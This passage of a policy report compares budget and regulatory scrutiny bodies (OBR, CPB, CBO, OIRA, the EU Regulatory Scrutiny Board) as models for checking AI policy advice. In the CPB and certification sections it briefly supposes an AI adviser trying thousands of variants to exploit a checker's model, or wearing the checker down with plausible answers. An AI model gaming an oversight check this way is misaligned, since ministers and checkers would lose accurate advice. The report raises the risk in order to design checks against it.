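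Each certified costing has an uncertainty rating. Analysts rate the data, the likely behaviour and the modelling separately, identify which of these causes most concern, and then give an overall rating (OBR, 2025). Legislators can therefore see which figures are weakest and why, but they cannot tell from a "high" rating whether a £1 billion saving might turn out to be £900 million or nothing.

Certifying an estimate is quicker than making one from scratch because the departments do most of the modelling. For the March 2025 forecast, the Treasury sent an initial package of policies on 5 March and its final decisions on 19 March, a week before publication. In autumn 2026 the equivalent period was about three and a half weeks. The Treasury had asked for more time to make decisions, and the OBR agreed partly because the new timetable would also give it longer to examine them.

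The OBR rarely refuses to certify a costing. It certified every costing on its list for November 2023, all but two in March 2022 (OBR, 2022) and all but three in October 2018 (OBR, 2018). This does not mean that the OBR approves whatever it receives, because departments revise most of the drafts before it decides. The final list does not show those disagreements, so an outsider would also need to see the first drafts to judge how strict the OBR is.

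### The welfare savings of March 2025

The Spring Statement of March 2025 is a good test of certification because the government badly needed the savings. The previous October, the OBR had forecast that the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, would meet the main borrowing rule with £9.9 billion to spare. By March, higher interest costs and weak tax receipts had turned that margin into a £4.1 billion shortfall. New policies then improved the figure by £14 billion, restoring the margin to £9.9 billion. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, the OBR told MPs that such thin margins inevitably mean small forecast changes may lead to a change in policy.

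Cuts to sickness and disability benefits provided much of the improvement. On 18 March ministers had announced reforms they expected to save more than £5 billion in 2029-30. City AM's *Spring Statement 2025* (2025) reported that the OBR judged the initial plans would save less than the government had intended, and that Reeves made further benefit cuts worth £500 million. An unpublished disagreement over an estimate therefore changed what some claimants were due to receive.

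HM Treasury's *Spring Statement 2025* (2025) described the OBR as "confirming" that the reforms would save £4.8 billion in 2029-30. The OBR's own account was much more qualified. The department had sent information on some measures late and without enough detail. The OBR certified some costings as highly uncertain, and one only as a provisional estimate needing more analysis. It did not certify two others, because the government had changed them after the deadline, but still used the government's figures. The costings volume of *Spring Statement 2025* singles out the changes to the standard allowance and health element of universal credit, the main working-age benefit, and these appear to be the two that were not certified.

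Livermore, a Treasury minister, later told the House of Lords that the Treasury had submitted notes for every policy before the deadline (*Government Departments*, 2025). This does not contradict the OBR, because a note can arrive on time without enough detail, and ministers can still change the policy afterwards.

The OBR also left most of the reforms' economic effects, including any rise in employment, out of its forecast because it had too little information from the government and no time to do its own analysis. An independent estimator could have been short of time too, but a certifier has less analysis of its own to use when the author's work is late. The largest planned saving, from tighter rules for a disability benefit, never happened because the government dropped the change that summer after its own MPs rebelled.

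### The CPB's manifesto costings

The CPB has costed manifestos before Dutch parliamentary elections since 1986. Parties that choose to take part must turn their promises into specific measures with amounts and dates. The CPB estimates how these measures would affect the public finances, employment and household purchasing power, using the same baseline for every party. Parties see provisional results in private and can adjust their measures before the bureau publishes all the results together.

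Voters can then compare the parties on equal terms, but only those that took part. Before the election of November 2023, Geert Wilders's PVV and Pieter Omtzigt's new party, NSC, both declined a CPB costing. Omtzigt had long argued that Dutch policymakers relied too heavily on the bureau's models. Declining did not stop the PVV from winning 37 of the 150 seats, more than any other party. A party may also decline because it lacks the staff to write out its measures, or because the models do not measure its main aims.

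A voluntary check on AI advice would have the same gap, since a ministry could choose not to submit a recommendation it had doubts about. With private trial runs, a party might revise its plans two or three times to get better results, but an AI system could try thousands of variants and keep the one that scores highest on the checker's model, which might be the one that best exploits the model's mistakes. A checking body would need to limit the number of trial runs and keep a record of them.

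| | CBO | OBR | CPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the estimate | The CBO, with a congressional committee's staff for most taxes | Government departments | The CPB |
| Cost to the checker | High | Lower, because departments do most of the modelling | High, but concentrated before elections |
| Speed | Days to months | About two to four weeks for a package | Weeks to months |
| Reliance on the author | The text of the bill | The method, much of the data and prompt answers | A detailed list of measures |
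| What readers learn | The likely cost compared with current law | Whether the government's figure is reasonable, and how uncertain it is | How the participating parties compare |

### Choosing a method for AI advice

A fresh estimate is the strongest of these checks because the checker does not have to accept the AI system's method. For the invented road charge, a checking body with its own traffic model might estimate £19 billion in the first year instead of the system's £24 billion. It would then know at least one figure was wrong and could look for the assumption that caused the difference. Agreement would also be reassuring, but less so if both estimates used the same data or the same AI model.

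Few recommendations would justify the expense of an independent estimate. The CBO could respond to a health insurance bill in two days because it already had a model, a baseline and specialists who had worked on the same policy. An AI adviser may be asked about road charges one day and prison sentences the next, and building a model for each would take longer than ministers are likely to wait.

Certifying estimates would let the body cover more policies than producing its own. The AI system would write a costing note, and the checker would question its data, its method and its assumptions about how people would respond to the policy. The OBR can do this well partly because it examines the same departments' forecasts at least twice a year and knows where their models tend to go wrong. A checker facing an unfamiliar AI system would lack that experience. The system could also keep producing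 plausible answers until the checker ran out of questions, without making the estimate any more accurate.

A checker's approval would influence people who never read the details. Economists who understood the policies fairly well wrote several pages of reservations, which the Treasury reduced to the word "confirming" in March 2025. If a body certifies AI advice that it only partly understands, it may make ministers more confident without making them better informed. It should therefore certify only individual claims that its own staff can explain, never the recommendation as a whole.

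Contesting a claim takes much less work. The revenue claim for the road charge depends on 400 billion chargeable miles a year, but total motor traffic in Great Britain, including lorries and buses, has been below 350 billion miles a year in recent years. At 6p a mile, the charge would raise less than £21 billion even if it discouraged no journeys. The checker can refute the claim with one official statistic, without building a model or understanding how the system reached its answer.

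Contesting has two drawbacks. The first is that almost any long analysis contains a mistake, so opponents of a policy could use trivial ones to discredit good advice. The body should therefore have to show that a flaw would change the recommendation, or at least a figure that ministers rely on. That test would exclude a misspelt reference but clearly include a shortfall of £3 billion or more in a tax meant to replace £24 billion. The second drawback is that ministers may treat the body's silence as approval. If the body spent an afternoon on the advice and found no flaws, it should publish both facts.

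A sensible body would use all three methods, starting with the one that takes the least work. It could check every recommendation it receives for serious flaws, certify the routine calculations that pass this check, and make its own estimate only where a large decision depends on one uncertain number. Congress similarly rations the CBO's time by giving committees priority over individual members.

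### What a verdict should contain

A full CBO estimate contains much of what a reader needs. According to National Taxpayers Union's *Further Improving CBO’s Cost Estimate Reports*, it includes a summary of the bill, the data sources, the significant uncertainties and, where necessary, a comparison with earlier versions. The two-page estimate for the health insurance credits is much less detailed. It states the policy and the assumed date of enactment precisely, but explains little of the method and gives no range.

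A verdict on AI advice should fit on a page and cover five things. For the road charge, it might read as follows, with an illustrative range:

| Part of the verdict | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | A charge of 6p a mile on every car and van will raise £24 billion in its first year |
| Method | The checker multiplied the rate by official mileage figures for cars and vans, then allowed for a fall in driving of up to 10% |
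| Finding and range | Contested: £17 billion to £20 billion is more likely |
| Not tested | The cost of collection, evasion, the effect on electric car sales, and whether drivers should pay by distance |
| What would change the finding | A different rate, an exemption for vans, VAT on the charge, or evidence that driving would fall by more than 10% |

Official estimates often don't state which details of a policy would alter the result if they changed, even though a small change can matter a great deal. In September 2025 the CBO estimated that permanently extending the health insurance credits would lower benchmark premiums by an average of 7.6% a year. Bloomberg Government's *ACA Tax Credit Plan to Grow Deficit by $349.8 Billion, Says CBO* (2025) reported that the reduction for 2026 could be just 2.4% if the extension became law after September, because insurers might not adjust their prices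 so late. A minister who knows which details matter can tell when a verdict is out of date. If one of those details changes, the verdict should lapse until the body has checked the new version.

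## Setting the rules and assumptions: the dispute over dynamic scoring

Two competent estimators can test the same claim with the same evidence and publish different figures, because some of the choices behind an estimate are conventions. These include how many years the estimate covers, whether it counts the policy's effect on economic growth, and what it assumes will happen without the policy. A checking body should settle these conventions before it receives a case, while nobody knows whom they will favour. Once a proposal is public, each side can calculate which convention helps it and argue for that one.

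In 2025, politicians in the United States argued over how to score the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main budget law. The act extended the tax cuts of 2017, many of which would otherwise have expired at the end of 2025, added new ones, and cut spending on Medicaid and food benefits. Congress passed it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. Politicians disagreed over whether the official estimates gave the bill enough credit for economic growth, and whether extending an existing tax cut should count as a cost.

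### What each kind of estimate counts

A conventional estimate of a policy's effect on the budget includes many changes in behaviour but assumes that nominal GDP, the total value of output at current prices, stays at its baseline level. A dynamic estimate also includes the policy's effects on output, employment, investment and interest rates, and the resulting changes to the budget.

*Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget Process* (Lynch and Gravelle, 2023) gives the example of a higher corporate tax rate. Companies would borrow more, because the tax system favors debt over shares, and a conventional estimate counts the revenue lost that way. If companies also invested less and so produced less, only a dynamic estimate would count the resulting loss of revenue. People sometimes call conventional estimates "static", which is wrong because they account for the extra borrowing.

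Elmendorf, Hubbard and Williams (2024) explain in *Dynamic Scoring* that a dynamic estimate, like a conventional one, leaves out interest on the bill's own borrowing. But if the bill raises interest rates, the dynamic estimate includes the higher cost of the government's existing debt.

A working paper by the CBO (2026) explains how the office traced the 2025 act's effects through the economy. In the long run, output depends on hours worked, on capital such as buildings and machines, and on productivity. The CBO combines them with a simple formula:

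growth in output ≈ growth in productivity + 0.4 × growth in capital + 0.6 × growth in hours worked

Lower tax rates encourage people to work more because each extra hour pays more, but people with more money can also afford to work less. The CBO estimates both responses for each tenth of the income distribution and phases them in over three years. It expected the House-passed version of the bill to raise the labour supply by 0.6% on average, according to American Action Forum's *CBO’s Dynamic Score of the OBBBA* (2025). By the formula, that alone would raise output by about 0.36%.

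Tax cuts can also encourage investment. If a company can deduct the full cost of a machine in the year of purchase, the machine does not have to earn as much to be worth buying, so more projects go ahead.

Government borrowing has the opposite effect, known as crowding out, because it takes up savings that could have financed private investment and raises interest rates. The CBO estimates that each extra percentage point of federal debt relative to GDP eventually raises the interest rate on ten-year government bonds by almost 0.02 percentage points, and that a one-point rise in that rate would reduce private investment by 4.6% a year. The CBO expected the House bill to add about 7 points to the debt ratio by 2034, according to the Tax Foundation economist McBride in *Will the Big Beautiful Bill Lead to an Economic Boom*. By these estimates, the extra debt would eventually raise the bond rate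 by about 0.14 points and lower investment by about 0.6%, before counting any gain from the bill's incentives.

The federal government owed the public roughly $30 trillion, so a rate increase of 0.14 percentage points would add about $42 billion a year to interest costs if it applied to all of that debt. The new rate would apply only gradually, but the debt also keeps growing.

In the first few years, tax cuts and extra spending also raise demand. The CBO estimates that a dollar of new demand adds $1.15 to output over four quarters but only $0.50 over eight, because the Federal Reserve responds by raising interest rates. The office relied entirely on its short-term model for 2025 and 2026, then moved to its long-term model in equal steps by 2030.

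### How the House came to require dynamic estimates

Congress has changed its rules on dynamic estimates several times. In 1997 the House allowed committee reports on major tax bills to include a dynamic estimate from the Joint Committee on Taxation, for information only. From 2003 the House required an analysis of economic effects for any bill from its tax committee that would amend the tax code. These analyses sometimes gave a range of budget effects, but never a single dollar figure.

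A 2015 rule extended the requirement to the CBO and to mandatory spending, which continues without an annual vote. It also limited the requirement to major bills, meaning those whose gross effect on the budget reached 0.25% of GDP in any year or that the chair of the relevant committee designated as major. The rule lapsed in 2019, but the House restored it in 2023, and it applied to the 2025 bill.

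Few bills are large enough to qualify. Elmendorf and colleagues examined about 2,700 CBO estimates published between 2019 and January 2024 and found one that crossed the threshold.

From 2015 to 2018, according to Lynch and Gravelle, the Joint Committee published one weighted average per bill, without the separate results behind it or any test of other assumptions. A single average can leave out a wide range of estimates. In 2014 the Joint Committee estimated that a tax reform plan would raise output by anything from 0.1% to 1.6%, depending on the model and its assumptions. The CBO's 2016 analysis of the President's budget contained 16 estimates of the effect on GDP, from 0.7% to 2.8%.

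### The 2025 act in numbers

The House passed its version on 22 May 2025. Under the conventional estimate, it would increase the primary deficit, meaning borrowing before interest, by $2.4 trillion over 2025-2034, with revenue falling by $3.7 trillion and spending by $1.3 trillion.

The dynamic estimate followed on 17 June. The CBO estimated that economic growth would reduce the primary deficit by $85 billion, but that higher interest rates would add $441 billion to the cost of existing debt. Together, these effects raised the estimated increase in deficits by $356 billion, to about $2.8 trillion. Supporters of dynamic scoring often expect it to make tax cuts look cheaper.

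The Senate then rewrote the bill, and the President signed the final version on 4 July. The CBO did not publish a dynamic estimate of the enacted law until February 2026. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for lower deficits, set out the results in *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion*. The $4.7 trillion includes interest on the new borrowing, which the official $2.8 trillion leaves out. It also covers 2026-2035, so the table uses the earlier ten years for both versions. The House figures come from CRFB's *OBBBA Would Cost More on a Dynamic Basis, Says CBO*.

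| Effect on deficits, 2025-2034 | House-passed bill | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Primary deficit, conventional | +$2.4 trillion | +$3.4 trillion |
| Total with interest, conventional | +$3.0 trillion | +$4.1 trillion |
| Feedback from growth | −$85 billion | −$280 billion |
| Extra interest caused by economic effects | +$517 billion | +$405 billion |
| Total with interest, dynamic | +$3.4 trillion | +$4.2 trillion |

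The enacted law cost more than the House bill, but the CBO expected it to raise output more, by an average of 0.7% compared with 0.5%. One likely reason is that the Senate made the deductions for equipment and domestic research permanent. In both versions, higher interest costs outweighed the gain from growth.

The House voted on its bill nearly four weeks before the bill's dynamic estimate came out in June. Senators could read that estimate before they voted on their own version, but the dynamic estimate of the final law came seven months after the law took effect.

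### Three models and one average

The Joint Committee also made its own dynamic estimate of the tax provisions, using three models of the economy. Its macroeconomic growth model uses statistical estimates of how people respond to policy, and allows for changes in demand. In its overlapping generations model, households of different ages plan their work and saving over a lifetime, and changes in demand have no effect. In its dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model, households plan over an unlimited future, and some of them cannot borrow or lend.

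The models also make different assumptions about what taxpayers expected, how the Federal Reserve would respond and how much borrowing crowds out investment. The assumption about expectations mattered a great deal in 2025. McBride explains that in the overlapping generations model, people expect the 2017 tax cuts to expire, so the extension surprises them and they work much more. In the other two models, people already expect at least part of the extension, so passing it changes their behavior less. The overlapping generations model gave an average increase in output of about 0.7% over the decade, while the average of all three models was 0.4%.

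The Joint Committee chooses the weights for each bill. For the 2017 tax act, it gave the growth and overlapping generations models 40% each and the third model 20%. For a 2018 bill, the weights were 40%, 30% and 30%, and for two bills in 2015, it used only the growth model.

The weights matter more when the models' results are further apart. For an extension of the 2017 tax cuts, the Tax Foundation reports results from 0.2% in the growth model to 0.9% in the third model, though the higher figure covers only 2030-2034. If the overlapping generations model had given 0.6%, the average would be 0.50% with the 2017 weights and 0.53% with the 2018 weights, but the growth model alone would give 0.2%. Dropping a model can therefore change the result much more than small adjustments to the weights, which have little effect.

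Averaging is reasonable when nobody knows which model is right. But whether taxpayers expected the tax cuts to continue is partly a factual question that a survey could help answer. A reader who sees only the average cannot tell that the models make different assumptions about those expectations.

### The White House's objection to the growth estimates

The administration argued that the CBO was too pessimistic. In Fox Business' *White House pushes back on 'remarkably low' GDP forecasts*, Joseph Lavorgna, counselor to the Treasury Secretary, complained that the office expected the economy to grow by only 1.8% a year. He said such slow growth was bound to mean weak revenue and large deficits.

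That is a fair challenge to the CBO's forecast of total deficits, but it has little bearing on the cost of the bill. A score measures only the change from the baseline, and faster growth would raise revenue with or without the bill. Faster growth could even make a tax cut more expensive, because the lower rate would apply to more income. To justify a lower cost estimate, the administration needed to show that the bill itself would cause more growth.

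The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated in *The One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) that the tax provisions in the Senate's draft would raise GDP by 4.6% to 4.9% within four years, and that the growth would reduce deficits by $2.1 trillion to $2.3 trillion over a decade. Other published estimates of the House and Senate versions ranged from a small fall in output to a rise of about 1%.

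McBride works for a think tank that generally favours lower taxes, but still found the council's figures too high. About half of the short-run growth came from extra consumer spending, but the council overstated the tax cuts behind that spending by leaving out some of the bill's tax increases. It also ignored the spending cuts, which would reduce demand. Even with these assumptions, McBride notes, the council expected the bill to add $1.1 trillion to deficits.

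### The baseline dispute

The administration also disputed the baseline. It claimed that the House bill would reduce deficits by $1.4 trillion if the baseline assumed that existing tax policy continued. By law, the CBO's baseline has to assume that temporary tax cuts expire on schedule, so it already included the extra revenue from higher taxes after 2025. A current-policy baseline leaves out that revenue, so extending the tax cuts is scored as costing nothing.

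The change of baseline moved the result by $3.8 trillion, from an increase of $2.4 trillion to a reduction of $1.4 trillion. Adding the CBO's estimate of economic effects to the conventional estimate moved it by $0.36 trillion, less than a tenth as much. Even the growth that White House economists predicted was worth at most $2.3 trillion. Most of the public argument about growth therefore concerned a smaller amount than the choice of baseline did.

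Supporters of a current-policy baseline have a reasonable point about consistency. The law treats spending differently from taxes. If a spending programme costs more than $50 million a year, the baseline generally assumes it continues after its expiry date. Extending such a programme can therefore count as free, while extending a temporary tax cut counts as a cost.

But Congress had already benefited from the expiry dates, because the official conventional cost of the 2017 act, $1,456 billion over ten years, counted its individual tax cuts only until they expired. If extending them is later scored as costing nothing, no official score ever includes the remaining years. Temporary spending has the same problem unless its first score counts the later years. A consistent rule would treat a policy as temporary in both the original score and the extension's score, or as permanent in both.

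The White House's two arguments are also inconsistent. The Council of Economic Advisers measured growth against a future in which the tax cuts expired, while the $1.4 trillion claim was based on a future in which they continued. If the tax cuts are assumed to continue, people already pay the lower rates, so an extension gives them no new reason to work or invest. An estimate that treats the extension as costing nothing should therefore also credit it with no growth.

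The Senate used a current-policy baseline. The Congressional Budget Act lets each chamber's Budget Committee decide which estimates to use in enforcing budget rules, and the Senate committee's chairman adjusted the baseline for this bill. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025) explains that the office prepared two estimates of the same Senate text, one against the chairman's baseline and one against its own. Publishing both was probably the best CBO could do, because it let anyone see how much the choice of baseline mattered, but the Senate used only the chairman's version to enforce its rules.

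In April, before the Senate bill existed, budget experts from both parties had accused the Senate majority of planning to "fabricate their own scores on the spot" (Concord Coalition, *Budget Experts Across Partisan Divides Agree*, 2025). They disagreed about budget policy, but all wanted consistent measures of cost.

### The arguments for and against dynamic scoring

The best argument for dynamic scoring is that leaving out an effect amounts to estimating it at zero, which is sometimes plainly wrong. Immigration is the clearest case. Conventional estimates assume that total output does not change, which implies that new immigrants can earn wages only if existing residents earn less. The agencies consider that implausible, so they leave out the immigrants' wages and the income tax on them but still count the benefits the immigrants would receive. As a result, nearly any bill that admits more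 people appears to increase the deficit.

Elmendorf and colleagues compare two bills that would have given more green cards to people with advanced degrees in science and technology. A conventional estimate put the cost of one at about $3 billion over a decade. For the other, the CBO made an exception by counting the new workers' taxes, and estimated that deficits would fall by about $110 billion. A difference that large comes mainly from the method, although the bills were not identical.

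Opponents reply that the extra effects are too uncertain. Elmendorf and colleagues show when this matters with an example in which the true effect of a policy is equally likely to be −1, 0, 1 or 2. An estimator who always answers 0 has a typical error of 1.2. One who ranks the four cases correctly and makes cautious estimates reduces the error to 0.6. But one who ranks them correctly and exaggerates, answering −3, −1, 2 and 4, has an error of 1.6, which is worse than always answering 0. A dynamic estimate therefore improves accuracy only if the estimator knows roughly which way the effect goes and does not overstate it.

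Dynamic estimates also take longer, as the 2025 timetable showed, so analysts may not know the economic effects in time for the private estimates a committee uses to redraft a bill. The added complexity can make estimates harder for legislators to follow and may lead to political pressure over assumptions that few people understand. But leaving out effects that everyone expects also damages trust in the estimates.

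A scoring rule that counts the growth effects of tax changes should also count those of spending. The House rule covers mandatory spending but not the annual appropriations that have traditionally funded most federal roads and research. A tax cut that encourages companies to invest can therefore receive credit for growth, while public investment with the same aim does not. This is a narrower version of Sarin's complaint that neutral rules can favour some policies.

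Dynamic scoring can make the same spending look cheaper or more expensive, depending on how Congress pays for it. In 2021 the CBO estimated that the economic effects of an increase in infrastructure spending would reduce its cost to the budget by about a third if Congress paid for it by cutting other programmes. If Congress borrowed the money, those effects would increase the cost by about a quarter. A conventional estimate would not show this difference.

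The evidence supports publishing dynamic estimates next to the conventional ones for large proposals where research shows the likely direction of the effects. Readers can then see how much of the result depends on the economic model, and can still use the conventional estimate to compare the proposal with earlier bills.

### Writing a bill to fit its score

Legislators write their bills with the scoring rules in mind. The easiest way to lower a bill's score is to give a tax cut an expiry date, so that the score includes only a few years of its cost. The tax section of the House bill would have cost $3.8 trillion as drafted. CRFB's *Permanent Ways & Means Bill Could Add $5.3 Trillion to Deficits* estimated that it would cost $5.3 trillion, or $1.5 trillion more, if Congress later extended all the expiring provisions.

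The enacted law uses the same method. Its tax breaks for tips, overtime and older people end after 2028. CRFB estimates that making all of the law's temporary measures permanent would raise its conventional cost, with interest, from $4.1 trillion to $5.6 trillion by 2034. An expiry date can be useful, for example by forcing Congress to review an experiment, but the 2017 tax cuts also had expiry dates, and Congress extended them.

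The score also depends on which years it covers. The official ten-year window began with fiscal year 2025, which had only three months left when the act passed, and most provisions took effect later. The score therefore included little more than nine years of costs. Moving the window forward one year raises the conventional total from $4.1 trillion to $4.5 trillion.

A scorekeeper can reduce these distortions without accusing anyone of bad faith. In May 2025, the Joint Committee produced a preliminary table, published by Punchbowl News, showing the effect of making some of the House bill's temporary tax provisions permanent. If every score of a temporary policy included such a table, the expiry date would obscure much less of the effect of making the policy permanent.

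### Rules for checking AI advice

An AI system that recommends a policy has to choose a baseline, a period and assumptions about behaviour, unless the person asking specifies them. It may choose differently the next time. A ministry could repeat the question until it gets convenient assumptions without requesting them. The scoring body should therefore publish default assumptions and recalculate every recommendation with them before judging the result.

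The invented road charge shows how much the defaults can matter. Suppose the body expects a charge of 6p a mile to raise £20 billion in 2028-29 if people drive as much as before, and £18 billion if they drive 10% less. On the OBR's figures, the fuel duty it replaces would be worth £27 billion that year with the planned rises, or about £23 billion without them. Leaving VAT aside, the effect on revenue would be:

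| | Duty rises as planned | Ministers freeze it again |
|---|---|---|
| Driving does not change | −£7 billion | −£3 billion |
| Driving falls by 10% | −£9 billion | −£5 billion |

The choice of baseline changes the estimate by £4 billion, twice as much as the assumption about how drivers respond. A checker who focused on that assumption would miss the larger source of disagreement, much as people debating growth did in 2025.

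A sensitivity table like this should accompany any verdict that depends on a disputed assumption. It has to be short, with one row or column for each assumption that could change the recommendation. The CBO already publishes suitable ranges for some of its assumptions. For example, it estimates that a dollar of new demand adds between $0.38 and $1.90 to output over a year, with a central estimate of $1.15. Its transparency plans for 2026 include helping readers judge how estimates would change if policies or circumstances differed (CBO 2026).

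The defaults should apply to both spending and taxes, and should cover the baseline, the number of years, the treatment of temporary policies and the conditions for counting effects on the wider economy. A legislature could reasonably choose the baseline and the number of years, since these are conventions, while the body's own economists set technical values such as how much less people drive when driving costs more. Publishing both sets of assumptions would show whether a disputed result came from a political choice or an economic judgement.

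The body also needs a rule for changing its defaults, because some will turn out to be wrong. In Washington, the Budget Committees, the CBO and the President's budget office must all approve a change to their common guidelines. By contrast, one chairman changed the Senate baseline for a single bill that his party wanted to pass. A body for AI advice should require joint approval, and should apply a new default only to recommendations it receives after announcing the change. It could also rerun a few old cases under the new default, so everyone can see which kinds of policy gain from it.

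Occasionally a default gives an absurd result in a case already under way, as the fixed-output rule does for immigration. The body should then publish the default result, the exception and its reasons together, and make the same exception in every similar case. The CBO counted immigrants' taxes in a 2014 estimate but not in a 2022 estimate of a similar proposal, so legislators received figures with opposite signs.

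## Reviewing the quality of the reasoning: OIRA and the EU Regulatory Scrutiny Board

Agreed rules help only if somebody checks that an analysis follows them, and the easiest way to check is to read it carefully. A reviewer who reads for quality checks whether the analysis describes a real problem, compares sensible options and backs its claims with evidence, and sends it back if it falls short. The reviewer does not produce a rival estimate, as the CBO does, or vouch for a particular figure, as the OBR does.

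Regulatory reviewers have checked the reasoning in impact assessments for decades. Their experience may apply to AI more directly than that of budget offices, because an impact assessment, like AI policy advice, usually sets out a problem, lists some options and recommends one.

### How OIRA reviews a rule

President Clinton set out the current American procedure in a 1993 executive order. A federal agency sends the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) a list of the rules it is planning and marks those it considers significant. OIRA can mark others as significant. A rule is significant if it would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, conflict with another agency's plans, alter the budgetary effect of benefits or grants, or raise new legal or policy questions. President Biden doubled the $100 million threshold in 2023, and President Trump restored it in January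 2025. OIRA can review almost any rule it wants under either threshold, because the criterion of new legal or policy questions is so broad.

The agency then submits the draft and explains why the rule is needed. For rules above the $100 million line, it must also estimate the costs and benefits and compare the rule with alternatives. An OIRA analyst reads the package and circulates it to other departments and White House offices, which may know of effects the agency missed. The analyst sends their comments to the agency along with OIRA's, and the agency revises or defends the draft. Companies and campaign groups can ask for meetings during the review.

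OIRA has 90 days to review a draft rule. The head of the President's budget office can extend the review once, by up to 30 days, and the agency can ask for longer, so a difficult review may last many months. OIRA clears most rules, often after changes. If it still objects, it can send the draft back with a return letter explaining why. John Graham, who ran the office under President George W. Bush, sent about 20 of these letters in his first year, but they have been rare since. An agency that expects a return letter will usually change the rule or withdraw it first.

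### A reviewer inside the President's office

OIRA serves the President, so its objections can be political as well as analytical. In 2011 it returned a draft rule limiting ozone pollution to the Environmental Protection Agency. Cass Sunstein, who then ran OIRA, gave analytical reasons in the return letter, including that newer scientific evidence would soon be available. He also wrote that President Obama had instructed the office to return the rule. An outsider cannot tell whether OIRA would have returned the rule for the analytical reasons alone.

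Until 2025, agencies that Congress had made partly independent of the President, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, did not have to submit their rules to OIRA for review. An executive order of February 2025 extended review to these "so-called independent agencies", with the stated aim of presidential supervision and control of the whole executive branch. Reg Report's *Trump, in executive order, asserts control over all agencies* (2025) notes that the order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks. According to Orrick's *OMB issues guidance for implementing executive order on agency accountability* (2025), guidance dated 17 April required these agencies to begin asking OIRA by 21 April which of their rules were significant.

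As a result, OIRA now gives more rules a second review, but it works for the President. A reviewer of AI advice in the same position would find it awkward to criticise a recommendation that the head of government had already praised.

### A rule that passes at 2% and fails at 3%

Many disputes in regulatory review concern the discount rate, the annual percentage by which analysts reduce future costs and benefits to compare them with money today. At a rate *r*, the value now of a benefit that arrives in *n* years is:

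present value = benefit ÷ (1 + *r*)ⁿ

Suppose a rule would bring a single benefit of $1 billion in 30 years, and that all of its costs fall today.

| Discount rate | Value today of the benefit | Net benefit if the rule costs $300 million | Net benefit if the rule costs $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $552 million | $252 million | $52 million |
| 3% | $412 million | $112 million | −$88 million |
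| 7% | $131 million | −$169 million | −$369 million |

The President's budget office decides which discount rates agencies use. Its 2003 guidance required agencies to report results at both 3%, roughly what savers had earned on government bonds after inflation, and 7%, roughly the pre-tax return on private investment. In November 2023 the Biden administration revised the guidance and made 2% the main rate, largely because bond returns had fallen. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to withdraw the revision and reinstate the 2003 version, which allows a rate below 3% only in an additional calculation for rules that affect future generations.

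With the same evidence, the same $500 million rule would therefore have shown a net benefit in an analysis written under the 2023 guidance and a net loss at both standard rates in one written after the guidance was withdrawn.

A quality reviewer can't settle which discount rate is right, since the answer depends partly on how much weight people today should give to people in the future. The reviewer can confirm that the analyst used a permitted rate and applied it to both costs and benefits. Asking for the break-even rate, at which costs equal benefits, would also help. That rate is about 4.1% for the cheaper rule and 2.3% for the more expensive one. An official who thinks the right rate is between 2% and 3% can then see that the cheaper rule's benefits exceed its costs throughout that range, while the more expensive rule's do so only below about 2.3%.

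### How the European board grades an assessment

The European Commission set up its Regulatory Scrutiny Board in 2015. It initially described the board as having seven full-time members, with a chair, three members from the Commission's staff and three from outside. They would take no part in the policy work they judged. Commission departments send the board their draft impact assessments before proposing a law, and the board grades each one "positive", "positive with reservations" or "negative".

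The middle grade lets a proposal go ahead with a list of faults to correct. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation* (October 2025), an opinion on what investment firms must disclose about sustainability, gives that grade on a second attempt. The board's *Impact assessment / 28th regime* (2026) gives a plain "positive" to a plan for a common EU framework for companies. In that opinion, the board warns that it read a draft, which may differ from the final version. People who read only the published assessment can't see how much the department improved it.

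The board is much stricter than the OBR, which rarely refuses a costing at the end of its process. In *Better regulation in the European Union needs a fresh start* (2026), the Brussels think tank Bruegel puts the share of negative opinions at about 40%, using figures from 2023. It adds that the board most often faults the definition of the problem and the comparison of options, and that only 40% of assessments estimate costs in full.

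After a negative opinion, the department normally has to revise its assessment and resubmit it. After a second one, the Commission's political leaders decide whether to proceed anyway. In 2022 they proceeded, despite the board's two objections, with a directive that made large companies responsible for human rights and environmental harm in their supply chains. The board had also criticised a related law on company reporting for burdening smaller firms and for thresholds that did not match those in other laws. In February 2025, less than a year after the directive became law, the Commission proposed delaying parts of it and cutting back the reporting law, partly to address the faults the board had found.

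The reversal alone does not show that the board was right and the politicians should have listened. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a study by the campaign group Transparency International EU, attributes it to closed consultations in which large companies and American interests had too many of the seats. The board may have found real weaknesses in the analysis even if lobbying explains why the law changed.

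### Laws proposed without an assessment

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board can grade an assessment only if one has been written. In 2023 it examined 50 impact assessments and 8 evaluations of existing laws, according to its *RSB Annual Report 2023*. In 2024 it examined three impact assessments, mainly because European elections and a change of Commission had slowed new legislation.

Activity recovered in 2025, but many proposals still had no assessment. The Council of the EU's *Handling of impact assessments within the Council* (2026) counts 116 proposals under the ordinary legislative procedure, 48 of which were in the Commission's work programmes. Twenty-three of those 48 had an impact assessment, another 23 had a staff document within three months of the proposal, and two had neither. None of the 741 detailed measures that the Commission issued under existing laws had its own impact assessment.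 Most of these measures were routine, such as protecting the name of a regional food, but Bruegel points out that some involve political choices and real costs.

Some proposals share an assessment with others. In 2025, eight joint assessments covered 27 initiatives, and one of these assessments covered 11. A reviewer would have less to say about each measure in a document covering 11 than about a measure assessed on its own.

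The largest gap was in the "omnibus" packages, which amend several laws at once to reduce the burden on business. Bruegel counts eight in 2025, all without an impact assessment. The Swedish Better Regulation Council's *RegWatchEurope scrutiny of the omnibus for simplification process* (2026) counts ten. The Commission justified skipping the assessments by calling the proposals urgent. Civil society groups complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

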